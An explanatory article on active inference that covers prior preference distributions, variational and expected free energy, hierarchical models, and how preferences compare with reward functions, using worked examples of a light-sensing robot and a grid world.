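# Prior preferences as goals in active inference, and whether they compose across levels

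## Active inference: models, policies and free energy

Active inference is a mathematical theory of perception and action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it as an account of the brain, and researchers have since used it to build simulated agents and machine-learning systems. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of how the world produces its sensations. It perceives by inferring which states of the world caused its sensations, and it acts to bring about the sensations it prefers. Its goals are a probability distribution over outcomes, with most of the probability on the outcomes it should bring about. Researchers call this the preference distribution, or the agent's prior preferences.

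The better-known alternative to active inference is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward. A 2025 review, *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, lists the two as the leading computational frameworks for systems that must perceive, decide and adapt to feedback.

### Origins

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) starts from the observation that a living thing survives only within a limited range of states. A fish out of water, for example, is outside that range. An organism that persists must therefore spend nearly all its time in states that are probable for its kind, which means keeping its average "surprise" low, in a technical sense defined below. The paper reports that colleagues who heard this always replied that they should then close their eyes and stay in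 a dark room. It answers that nobody can do this for long, because dehydration or low blood sugar soon leads to surprising states.

Friston and colleagues tested the idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a car has to park near the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They first described where the car should end up, as a narrow bell-shaped distribution around the parking spot. They then tuned the forces in a training environment until all paths led there, and ran the agent through sixteen trials with its own actions switched off, so that it learned to expect this motion. When they put it on the ordinary hill, those forces were gone, but the agent could now act to reduce the difference between the motion it expected and the motion it sensed. The car backed up, gathered speed and climbed.

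The agent has no reward or value function. The authors acknowledged that the test was easy, because they had given the agent the true form of the equations behind its sensations and it had to learn only the parameters. The goal came from the experimenters, who built it into the training environment. A follow-up paper, *What is value*, extended the approach of replacing cost functions with prior beliefs to problems in discrete time.

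### A robot and two rooms

The mountain car moves through continuous positions and speeds, but much of the later work uses discrete models. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the decision tasks researchers study, which often offer a series of separate alternatives.

In an invented example, a robot moves between a charging room, which is usually lit, and a storeroom, which is usually dark. It cannot directly sense which room it is in, so the room is a hidden state. Its observation is the reading from its light sensor, "light" or "dark". It can stay or cross to the other room. A policy, written π, is a sequence of actions, so a robot that plans one move ahead has two policies. The literature uses five standard letters for the remaining parts.

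| Symbol | Name | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | observation matrix | "light" has probability 0.9 in the charging room and 0.1 in the storeroom |
| B | transition matrix, one per action | staying keeps the room; crossing always changes it |
| C | preference distribution | "light" 0.9, "dark" 0.1 |
| D | initial-state prior | 0.5 for each room |
| E | habit prior | stay 0.75, cross 0.25 |

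A, B, D and E make up the robot's generative model, its probabilistic account of how hidden states and its own policies produce observations. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any history. For example, the probability that the robot starts in the storeroom, reads "dark", crosses out of habit and then reads "light" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.10. The model may be wrong. If the bulb in the charging room burns out, A stays the same until the robot learns of the change. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, separate the generative model from the generative process, which is whatever actually produces the readings.

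C was not used in that multiplication. The robot has two distributions over its next reading, one that it predicts and one that it prefers (C), and they may be very different. The terminology tends to obscure this difference. The comments in a software routine for such models, reprinted in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, describe C as a "prior over future outcomes", which could equally describe an ordinary forecast.

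Conventions vary a little. Torresan and colleagues place the preferences on hidden states, while Da Costa and colleagues allow either states or observations. Not every account has a separate E. Habits also need not be fixed in advance. In *Active inference and learning*, the agent acquires them as the constant aspects of its goal-directed behaviour.

### Four measures of information

All of the theory's quantities come from four measures. With natural logarithms their unit is the nat.

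The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln P(o). It measures how improbable the outcome was under a given distribution, not a feeling of astonishment. If the robot gives "light" a probability of 0.9 and "dark" 0.1, a "light" reading carries 0.105 nats of surprise and a "dark" reading carries 2.303.

Entropy is the average surprise that a distribution assigns to its own outcomes. For the 0.9/0.1 distribution, it is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. For an even split, it is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes.

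The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. Tull, Kleiner and St Clere Smithe (2023), in *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, define it as a difference: the average surprise under Q of outcomes that really follow P, minus the entropy of P. In symbols,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) ln [P(o) / Q(o)].

Let P be the even split and Q the 0.9/0.1 distribution. When outcomes follow P, the average surprise under Q is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.204 nats, and subtracting P's entropy of 0.693 leaves a divergence of 0.511. Swapping P and Q gives 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same, but it is not a distance in the everyday sense because its value depends on their order. The order also determines which kinds of mismatch between prediction and preference are penalized most.

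Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of the observation minus the average entropy that remains once the hidden state is known. When the robot has no idea where it is, both readings are equally likely, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Knowing the room would reduce this to 0.325. The mutual information is therefore 0.368 nats, which is also the average divergence between the robot's beliefs after a reading and its beliefs before. For future observations under a policy, this quantity is called information gain.

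### Variational free energy and perception

Suppose the sensor reads "light". The joint probability of this reading and the charging room is 0.45, and that of the reading and the storeroom is 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the robot should now believe it is in the charging room with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The denominator is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the reading. This sum is easy to compute for two rooms, but hard for a world with thirty yes-or-no features, which has more than a billion states.

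Active inference borrows its way round this from statistics. The agent picks an approximate belief q over hidden states and adjusts it to minimise the variational free energy,

F(q) = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln P(o, s)].

Every term depends only on the agent's own belief and its generative model. F also equals the divergence of q from the exact Bayesian posterior plus the surprise of the observation, −ln P(o). A divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal exactly when q is the correct posterior. Minimising F therefore moves q towards the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. In models of realistic size, the agent usually cannot tell how close q is to that posterior because, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, the divergence is generally unknowable away from the minimum.

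*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) also writes F as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the prior, and accuracy is the log-probability of the observation, averaged over the new belief. For the robot that has just read "light", three candidate beliefs score as follows.

| Belief that it is in the charging room | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
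|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.204 | 1.204 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | −0.325 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 |

If the robot ignores the reading, its belief adds no complexity but explains the reading badly. Jumping to certainty would explain the reading best, but would move the belief further from the prior than one noisy reading warrants. Free energy is lowest at a belief of 0.9, the Bayesian answer, where it equals the surprise of the reading, 0.693. In active inference, perception is only this minimization, and the robot's preferences play no part in it.

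### Choosing a policy

The agent treats its own policy as one more unknown to infer. Tull and colleagues remark that this may seem surprising, since an agent would appear to know what it is doing. The rule they derive, with the habit prior written out, is

plan(π) = softmax( ln E(π) − F(π) − G(π) ).

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results form a probability distribution. Each policy's probability is therefore proportional to E(π) × e^(−F(π)) × e^(−G(π)).

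F(π) is the variational free energy of the observations so far, computed on the assumption that the agent is following π. It matters once a policy is under way. Suppose the robot has read "dark" and then, one action later, "light". This pair of readings has a probability of 0.41 under a policy that began with crossing and 0.09 under one that began with staying, so the readings are more than four times as probable under the crossing policy. With exact inference, F is 0.89 for the crossing policy and 2.41 for the staying policy. Before the first action, F is the same for both policies and doesn't affect the choice between them.

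G(π) is the expected free energy, which scores the future the agent predicts under policy π. Lower scores are better. The agent's goals, encoded in C, enter the rule only through G.

Suppose the robot has read "dark" once, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 to being in the storeroom. It predicts "light" with probability 0.18 if it stays and 0.82 if it crosses, while its preference distribution gives "light" a probability of 0.9. Under the standard definition, G is then about 1.76 for staying and 0.35 for crossing. With no habits, the robot would cross with probability 0.80, but its habit favors staying three to one, which lowers the probability to 0.58. Many models also multiply G by a precision parameter, and a value of 2 would raise the probability to 0.85. Da Costa and colleagues link this parameter to confidence and to the firing of dopamine neurons, but they distinguish this hypothesis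 about brains from the general principle. The agent may then sample a policy from the distribution over policies, or take the action with the highest total probability across them.

Other papers write the rule differently. Da Costa and colleagues give softmax(−G). Torresan and colleagues and *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* both make softmax(−G) the prior over policies and arrive at softmax(−G − F), which is the rule above when habits favour no policy over another. Sajid and colleagues report a heuristic argument by contradiction for why an agent should expect itself to follow policies with low G. An agent that did not expect this would infer and pursue policies that fail to minimise free energy, and so would not be an active inference agent. They concede that this leaves open how to construct G. The argument looks close to a definition, and it would be unlikely to persuade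 someone who doubted that the definition fits real agents.

### Models with several levels

A hierarchical model stacks models so that the output of one becomes the input of another. The upper level sends signals that set the context for the lower level, and it usually changes more slowly. *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2018) simulates reading with a model in which a sequence of lower-level states unfolds during each step of the upper level. *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* uses the same arrangement for speech, where a belief about the phrase holds steady while beliefs about the words change.

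D often links one level to the next. *The graphical brain* describes a deep model in which the outputs of one model specify the initial states of a subordinate one. In the 2018 model, the upper level also acts on the lower level's preferences, through C. The robot could have an upper level whose hidden state is the current shift, either "recharge" or "deliver", with each shift lasting many moves between rooms. The upper level would give the lower level a preference for "light" on a recharge shift and perhaps for "dark" on a delivery shift.

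### How to read a string diagram

Some papers on joining models use string diagrams, a graphical notation from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. In Tull and colleagues' version, diagrams are read from bottom to top. A wire stands for a set of possible values, such as the two rooms or the two readings. A box stands for a channel, a conditional probability distribution that gives a distribution over the values on its output wire for each value on its input wire. For example, A is a channel from rooms to readings. A box with no input wire is a plain distribution, such as D. A box with no output wire is an effect, a function that gives each value a non-negative number. These numbers need not sum to one.

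One joins two boxes by connecting the output of the lower to the input of the upper and summing over the values on the shared wire. Placing A on top of D gives the predicted distribution over readings, 0.5 for each. Placing an effect worth 5 on "light" and 0 on "dark" on top of that distribution leaves no loose wires, so the diagram gives a single number, the expected value 2.5. Another symbol copies a wire, so that one room can feed both the sensor and the next transition. A further symbol discards a wire, which means summing over values that no longer matter.

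A generative model with an input wire is an open model, and hierarchical models consist of open models connected to one another. The diagrams run upwards from causes to effects, so the "higher" levels of a hierarchy are at the bottom of the page. Tull and colleagues think the advantage of these diagrams over ordinary network graphs is that you can write down a model and calculate with it in the same diagram.

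### Three questions about preferences

The robot's preference for "light" is one line in a table, and it raises three questions. Is a preference distribution a forecast, a reward function in different notation, or neither? If models with their own preferences are joined, as levels of one agent or as separate agents, do those preferences all follow from one joint distribution over outcomes, or can they conflict? Does a system have a goal because it contains a preference distribution?

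## How a preference distribution steers choice

The preference distribution C affects the agent's choice of policy only through the expected free energy, G(π), which compares C with what the agent predicts under each policy.

### Two ways to write expected free energy

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, define the score for a single future moment as

G(π) = Σ Q(o, s|π) [ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o, s)].

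Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation, and Q(o, s|π) is the agent's joint prediction of both under the policy. P̃ is a "biased" model of the future, in which observations follow the agent's preferences instead of its forecast:

P̃(o, s) = C(o) × Q(s|o, π).

The second factor is the belief about the state that the agent would hold after observing o. Putting this product into the definition and collecting terms gives

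G(π) = −Σ Q(o|π) ln C(o) − Σ Q(o, s|π) ln [Q(s|o, π) / Q(s|π)].

The first term is the average surprise of the predicted observations under C, which is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second term subtracts the information gain, so informative policies score better.

Bayes' rule leads to the other form. The ratio Q(s|o, π) / Q(s|π) equals P(o|s) / Q(o|π), and substituting this gives

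G(π) = Σ Q(o|π) ln [Q(o|π) / C(o)] − Σ Q(o, s|π) ln P(o|s).

The first term is now the risk, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the preference distribution to the predicted observations. The second is the ambiguity, the average entropy of an observation once the state is known. The two forms are equal if the agent's belief after an observation is the exact Bayesian one. If the belief is approximate, a further divergence term appears.

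We can check both forms on the robot from the previous section, which has just read "dark" and must decide whether to stay or cross. The risk of staying is 0.18 ln(0.18/0.9) + 0.82 ln(0.82/0.1) = 1.436 nats.

| | Stay | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "light" | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Risk | 1.436 | 0.029 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average surprise under C | 1.907 | 0.501 |
| Information gain | 0.146 | 0.146 |
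| G | 1.761 | 0.355 |

Risk plus ambiguity gives the same G as average surprise minus information gain. The sensor works equally well in both rooms, so the whole difference between the policies comes from the preference for "light".

Information matters more if the robot has no idea which room it is in and its lens is dirty. With a dirty lens, the sensor reads "light" half the time in either room. The robot can wipe the lens before its next reading or leave it dirty. Either way, it predicts "light" with probability 0.5, so the risk is 0.511. Ambiguity is 0.693 with the dirty lens and 0.325 with the clean one, so G is 1.204 for leaving the lens dirty and 0.836 for wiping it. The difference of 0.368 nats equals the information gain of a clean reading. Without habits, the robot wipes the lens with probability 0.59, although doing so makes "light" no more likely.

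For a policy of several steps, G is the sum of the scores at each step. For agents that are still learning their model, G usually includes another term, called novelty, which rewards observations that would be informative about the model's parameters, such as the entries of A or B. The information gain described above concerns only the current hidden state.

### Preferences over observations or over hidden states

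The robot's C is a preference distribution over readings. A designer could instead define preferences over rooms and measure risk as the divergence between the predicted and preferred distributions over rooms, leaving ambiguity unchanged. Millidge and colleagues call the two versions mathematically equivalent, though they allow that behaviour may differ. Their proof assumes that C(o) × Q(s|o, π) and C(s) × P(o|s) are the same joint model. They generally differ, because only the first contains a belief that changes with the policy.

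The difference appears even when the two preferences are matched as closely as possible. Suppose the robot prefers the charging room with probability 0.9. If it were in that room with probability 0.9, its sensor would read "light" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the corresponding preference over readings is 0.82 for "light" and 0.18 for "dark". After a "dark" reading, the scores are as follows.

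| | G for staying | G for crossing | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference over rooms | 2.083 | 0.325 | 0.85 |
| Preference over readings | 1.296 | 0.325 | 0.73 |

Crossing matches the preference perfectly in both rows. Staying has a higher risk when the preference is over rooms than when it is over readings, because sensor noise makes the rooms harder to tell apart by their readings. If the preference over readings is derived from the preference over rooms in this way, risk over readings can never exceed risk over rooms.

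Whether the preferences are over readings or rooms also determines what counts as success. If the robot's model included a torch, a robot with preferences over readings could score well by sitting in the storeroom and pointing the torch at its sensor. Preferences over rooms prevent this, but the score then depends on where the robot believes it is, so a robot that is wrongly confident it has reached the preferred room scores as well as one that has reached it.

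### Hard, soft and time-varying preferences

Torresan and colleagues say that the active inference literature had paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preference distribution. They distinguish hard preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one outcome, from soft preferences, which spread it over several. For instance, if an agent must reach a particular tile in a grid, a soft preference could give each tile a probability that falls with its distance from the goal.

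The other choice concerns time. G adds up a risk for every future step, and nothing requires C to be the same at each one. With a single fixed C, the agent should reach the goal as soon as possible and has no guidance about the route. With goal shaping, the designer writes a different preference distribution for each step, so that together they trace a path through intermediate goals. (In a hierarchical model, a higher level may supply such subgoals.)

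The experiment combined these two choices to give four kinds of agent and ran ten of each in a 3 × 3 grid. Every agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right one. It could observe which tile it was on, so ambiguity was zero and the distinction between states and observations disappeared. Each move had a fixed effect that the agent had to learn. The agents also had no record of their past actions, so they had to use the tiles they had visited to infer which policy they had been following.

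Training lasted 200 episodes of five steps each. Five steps allow four moves, each in one of four directions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 policies. Only the six orderings of two moves down and two moves right reach the goal, all on the last step.

| Preference | Goal shaping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | yes | all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft | yes | slower to learn; success fell below 100% in several episodes even after the seventeenth |
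| Soft | no | a sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes |
| Hard | no | a milder drop near episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes |

Torresan and colleagues report that the unshaped agents reached the goal 15% of the time with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. These look like shares of time steps, since an agent can be on the goal tile only on the last of five steps, so a perfect agent would score 20%. If so, the agents succeeded in roughly 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, the difference is too small to show much about soft goals in general.

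Shaping clearly helped the agents reach the goal, but the shaped agents settled on one route and so learned less about what the other moves do. The unshaped agents made more mistakes, but they discovered all six routes and ended with a more accurate model of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this, since the grid had no obstacles.

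Soft preferences also caused a problem for the shaped agents. In a world where every move has only one possible result, no policy can produce a spread-out distribution over tiles, so none can match a soft preference. For these agents, the risk of every policy the paper plots settled between 2 and 4 nats, and did not clearly separate routes that reach the goal from routes that miss it.

### Why an unfamiliar policy can look less risky

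Without shaping, agents sometimes assigned a lower G to failing policies than to successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to how uncertainty affects the risk term.

Suppose there are four possible places and the agent has the hard preference C = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). If the agent is certain that a policy leads to a wrong place, the risk is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. If it has no idea where the policy leads, it predicts each place with probability 0.25, and the risk is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.97) + 0.75 ln(0.25/0.01), or about 2.1 nats. The flat prediction diverges less from the preference than a confident prediction of a wrong place does.

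For one step, this seems reasonable. The unknown policy might reach the goal, but the agent still prefers a policy that is certain to reach it, which has a risk of only 0.03. Applying the same C at every step causes a problem, because a correct route through the grid spends its first three steps on tiles that are not the goal. In the four-place example, a familiar policy that arrives on the fourth step would accumulate 3 × 4.6 + 0.03, or about 13.8 nats of risk. A wholly unfamiliar policy would accumulate 4 × 2.1, or about 8.3. The agent would therefore rate the familiar, correct policy below the unfamiliar one. Hard preferences with shaping avoid this, since each step has its own target and the correct route matches all of them.

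The unshaped agents still reached the goal in most episodes. An uncertain policy has a high variational free energy, which lowers its probability in the softmax rule, although this was not enough for some failing policies. The agents benefited more from choosing the move with the highest total probability across policies, instead of following the single most probable policy. All six correct routes begin with a move right or down, so their combined probability could exceed that of a failing policy that was more probable than any one of them.

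Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit in the effect. An agent that tries an unfamiliar policy finds out where it leads, so the risk term encourages exploration, as the novelty terms also do. In some agents, the failing policies did lose probability, but only from about episode 160 of 200.

They recommend softer preferences to limit the problem, but the toy case gives little support for this. If C changes to (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), the familiar route accumulates 6.3 nats and the unfamiliar policy 0.7, so the unfamiliar policy leads by about 5.5 nats, as before. The toy case doesn't refute them, since their soft preferences favoured tiles near the goal and agents are rarely wholly ignorant of a policy, but it does show that flattening C is not enough by itself.

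### Where the preference distribution comes from

In most published simulations, the researcher writes C by hand. This is easy when the task has one obvious end state, but Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) argue in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* that it is harder when short-term and long-term preferences differ. They note that several studies used the final goal as the preference at every time step, and they regard choosing C as the same problem as designing a reward.

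When researchers test active inference in environments built for reinforcement learning, they often derive C from the environment's reward. They treat the reward signal as one more observation and give high rewards a high preferred probability. This provides goal shaping only if the environment gives rewards along the way, not just at the end.

An agent can also learn C from its own experience. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, did this with a procedure they call Pepper. The agent keeps a count for each kind of outcome or state, starting at 1, and its preference for each is on average that count divided by the total. After every episode it adds to the counts of whatever it encountered. With four kinds of tile, all preferences start at 0.25. If each encounter adds one to the count, six encounters with ice turn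 the counts into 7, 1, 1 and 1, so the preference for ice rises to 0.7. (In mathematical terms, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and the agent samples its preferences from that distribution.)

Sajid and colleagues first trained the agent's world model on random behaviour and then froze it, so that later changes in behaviour could come only from changed preferences. They tested the agent on FrozenLake, a standard grid of ice, holes and a goal, with the reward removed. In an unchanging grid, the agent developed strong preferences and stayed within a small area. When the researchers kept rearranging the tiles, its preferences remained uncertain and it kept exploring. They ran similar tests in a small three-dimensional room.

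The agent comes to prefer whatever it has often encountered, and its preferences then lead it to encounter more of the same. Nothing in the procedure ensures that these preferences are useful to a designer or good for the agent. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. An agent might acquire stable preferences this way, but the method gives no reason to expect that it would learn to prefer the goal tile to a hole.

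Shin and colleagues propose learning C from an expert's behaviour. The agent watches demonstrations of a task and infers which observations the expert was aiming for at each stage, so it learns short-term and long-term preferences together. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from behaviour. They report results comparable to established methods in that field. The designer no longer has to write C, but the goal still comes from outside the agent, through the choice of expert.

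### The dispute over the derivation

The theory's appeal rests partly on the claim that planning follows from the same principle as perception. Millidge and colleagues object that the usual argument for this, that an agent must expect itself to go on minimising free energy, doesn't say which function of the future it should minimise. They propose an alternative to G, the free energy of the future:

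FEF(π) = Σ Q(o, s|π) [ln Q(s|o, π) − ln P̃(o, s)].

It differs from G only in its first term, which uses the agent's belief after the observation instead of the belief before it. They argue that this is the natural extension, because variational free energy also compares the belief after an observation with the model. Subtracting the two definitions gives

G(π) = FEF(π) − information gain.

On this account, G includes a drive to gather information because researchers defined it that way. Millidge and colleagues add that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on the average surprise under C, just as variational free energy is an upper bound on ordinary surprise, so minimising it tightens the bound. When inference is accurate, G is lower than the average surprise, and minimising G can widen the gap between them.

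They also offer a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence of the agent's full prediction of states and observations from its biased model. It includes an information-gain term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so one quantity could serve for both perception and planning.

The robot with the dirty lens gives a way to compare the three. With exact inference, their values are as follows.

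| | Wipe the lens | Leave it dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| Expected free energy | 0.836 | 1.204 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Only expected free energy gives the robot a reason to wipe the lens. The free energy of the future is the same here whether or not the robot wipes it. Millidge and colleagues make the stronger claim that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. This is true if preferences enter the biased model through the likelihood of observations given states, because information gain then counts as a penalty. They also say that their replacement will produce the same information-seeking as expected free energy. In this example it doesn't, because its other term is 0.368 nats larger for the clean lens, which exactly cancels the information gain. When preferences are over observations and inference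 is exact, the replacement reduces to risk alone.

The 2020 paper by Millidge and colleagues makes a better case against the standard derivation of G than for its own alternative. It doesn't dispute that G is useful in practice. Its argument covers only discrete-time models, and it allows that the continuous-time theory might supply the missing justification. Defenders of G do appeal to that theory. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) attributes the form of G to the path-integral formulation of the free energy principle, which assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. If that derivation is sound, it would answer the objection from outside the discrete-time models.

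Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) keep variational free energy as the quantity to minimise but change the model. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, they multiply the generative model by a preference distribution over states and by three further factors, called epistemic priors. The first gives more weight to actions that keep many states reachable, the second to states with unambiguous observations, and the third to observations that would teach the agent about the model's parameters. If the condition of the lens counts as part of the state, the second factor would weight a clean lens by e^(−0.325) = 0.72 and a dirty one by e^(−0.693) = 0.50. They prove that the variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term and a constant.

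*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) makes a slightly weaker claim about an earlier form of the construction, that it minimises a bound on expected free energy. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds factors for more groups of parameters.

The proof shows that planning with G can take the form of variational inference, but it is less clear that it shows why an agent should plan this way. The epistemic priors are the ones that make the equation hold, and they depend on beliefs the agent is still computing, which a prior normally does not. A follow-up paper, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), addresses this circularity by removing the unusual priors and writing their effect as explicit entropy terms added to the ordinary free energy. It finds that proper planning over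 policies requires one more term, which stops the agent from counting on lucky outcomes. In three grid worlds, agents with all the terms did better than agents that lacked either kind of term.

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) separates the same ingredients by comparing three objectives under one inference procedure. With only the planning correction, the agent pursues its goals properly but has no drive to seek information.

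According to Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, only the choice of entropy terms is specific to active inference. Without those terms, minimising the free energy of a model that includes preferences gives KL control, a known method that steers predicted states towards preferred ones and puts no value on information. This agrees with the 2020 paper's central claim that minimising free energy alone does not produce a drive to seek information.

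## Preference distributions compared with reward functions

A reward function gives each outcome a number, and a reward maximiser chooses the policy with the highest expected total. A designer can turn such a function into a preference distribution in one step. Given a reward r(o) for every outcome and a positive number β,

C(o) = exp(β r(o)) / Σ exp(β r(o′)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use this formula and describe β as a measure of how motivated the agent is to occupy the most rewarding states. Suppose "light" is worth 1 to the robot and "dark" is worth 0. The robot's preference for "light" is then 0.73 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.993 at β = 5.

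The inverse is

r(o) = (1/β) ln C(o) + constant.

At β = 1, the robot's usual preference of 0.9 for "light" corresponds to a reward gap of ln 9, or 2.20. Adding any constant to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the distribution is normalized.

Researchers who favour active inference accept this translation. Sajid and colleagues, in their 2019 comparison of the two frameworks, concede that one could read a reward function as a log preference, or the reverse. Putting the formula into the expected free energy of a single step gives

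G(π) = −β × expected reward − information gain + constant.

A reward maximiser uses only the expected reward. If it and an active inference agent both infer exactly and search for policies in the same way, any difference between their choices must come from the information gain and from β, which sets the information gain's relative weight.

### Scale and normalisation

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves a reward maximiser's best policy unchanged, but it can change an active inference agent's. Suppose one policy has an expected reward 0.3 higher than another's, but the other yields 0.5 nats more information. At β = 1, the informative policy has the lower G, by 0.2. At β = 2, the reward difference contributes 0.6, so the rewarding policy has the lower G, by 0.1. The preferred policy changes at β ≈ 1.67. Doubling every reward at β = 1 has the same effect as doubling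 β, so C encodes the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) writes the agent's objective as expected reward plus 1/β times the information gain, so 1/β sets how much reward a nat of information is worth. Raising the precision parameter that many models place in front of G scales both terms equally, which makes the agent pick the top-ranked policy more often but does not change the ranking. A designer whose robot spends too long wiping its lens therefore has to sharpen C by raising β, though the value may not need to be extreme. A reading with two possible values carries at most 0.693 nats, so if the reward gap is 0.3, any β above 2.31 ensures that the information from one such reading never outweighs the gap.

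The missing constant matters when the agent can finish a task early. A penalty of 1 per step then makes a reward maximiser hurry, but the conversion to C removes that penalty. The designer can restore it by treating "finished" as an outcome with its own preference. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward doesn't change which policy is best.

C must also sum to one, which is always possible with finitely many outcomes and finite rewards but can fail with infinitely many outcomes. If a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel and there is no limit on parcels, exp(βn) grows with the number of parcels n, so the sum is infinite and no C exists for any positive β. A reward that is the same for every number of parcels has no C either. A reward of −2 ln n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has one only if β is greater than one half.

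Converting a preference distribution into a reward function can also fail. If C gives an outcome zero probability, the corresponding reward is minus infinity, and a policy with any chance of that outcome has infinite risk. The zero prohibits the outcome absolutely, which no finite reward can do. These limits rarely matter in practice, since most discrete models have finitely many outcomes and designers can keep every entry in C above zero.

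### Matching a distribution and maximising a reward

Sajid and colleagues see a more substantial difference in how the agent uses its preferences. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an active inference agent tries to make outcomes occur in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

Suppose the agent observes two possible outcomes without error, and C assigns probability 0.8 to the better one and 0.2 to the worse one. Ambiguity is then zero, so G equals the risk.

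| Policy | G |
|---|---|
| The better outcome for certain | 0.223 |
| The better outcome with probability 0.8, the worse with 0.2 | 0 |
| The worse outcome for certain | 1.609 |

The agent ranks the better outcome above the worse one, but ranks a gamble between them above both. No reward function on these outcomes gives that ranking, because the expected reward of a gamble always lies between the rewards of its two outcomes.

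This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the account of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. According to the axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p to one that gives B with probability p, if both gambles give the same outcome C the rest of the time. If A and C are both the better outcome, B is the worse one, and p = 0.2, then the first gamble gives the better outcome for certain and the second is the 80/20 gamble. The agent should therefore prefer the certain outcome, but it prefers the 80/20 gamble.

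The usual defence of the axiom is that people who violate it undo their own choices, as this agent would. It would give up the better certain outcome for the gamble. One time in five it would get the worse outcome, and if it could then choose again between the two, it would choose the one it had just given up. A defender of active inference might reply that animals need a mixture, such as mostly food and some water, but a reward maximiser can also produce a mixture over time if its reward for food falls as it fills up. It doesn't need to prefer a gamble at any single moment.

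Since G scores one action sequence at a time, the randomness has to come from the world or from the agent's ignorance. This is also why an unfamiliar policy could look less risky in Torresan and colleagues' grid.

Sensor noise weakens the effect. Let the two outcomes now be hidden states, and let C give 0.8 to the sensor reading that usually accompanies the better state.

| Sensor accuracy | G, better state for certain | Lowest G from any mixture of states |
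|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | no mixture does better |

The noise already spreads the readings, so the agent has less to gain from spreading its states. If all the variation in the readings comes from the sensor, there is no information gain, so G is just the average surprise under C. This is an expected reward with its sign reversed, and the axiom holds.

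A larger β also shrinks the effect. Doubling β turns C = (0.8, 0.2) into (0.94, 0.06), and the certain better outcome then scores only 0.061 nats worse than the best gamble. Reinforcement learning can match distributions too. Sajid and colleagues point to state marginal matching, a method that steers the distribution of visited states towards a target.

### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers have also recast planning as inference, in an approach called control as inference. The designer multiplies the agent's predictive model by exp(r) for each outcome, then infers which actions fit the result. This is the same exponential translation, so having a preference distribution doesn't distinguish active inference from control as inference. Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley compared the two in 2020 and attributed the main difference to how each builds value into its generative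 model.

Nuijten and colleagues, in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, locate the difference in the entropy terms that the previous section described. They set out four objectives that can share a single C. The table below applies these to three invented choices:

- **Long shot:** a 1% chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise nothing, against a certain reward of 3, with β = 1.
- **Mixture:** the 80/20 gamble against the certain better outcome, with C = (0.8, 0.2) and no sensor noise.
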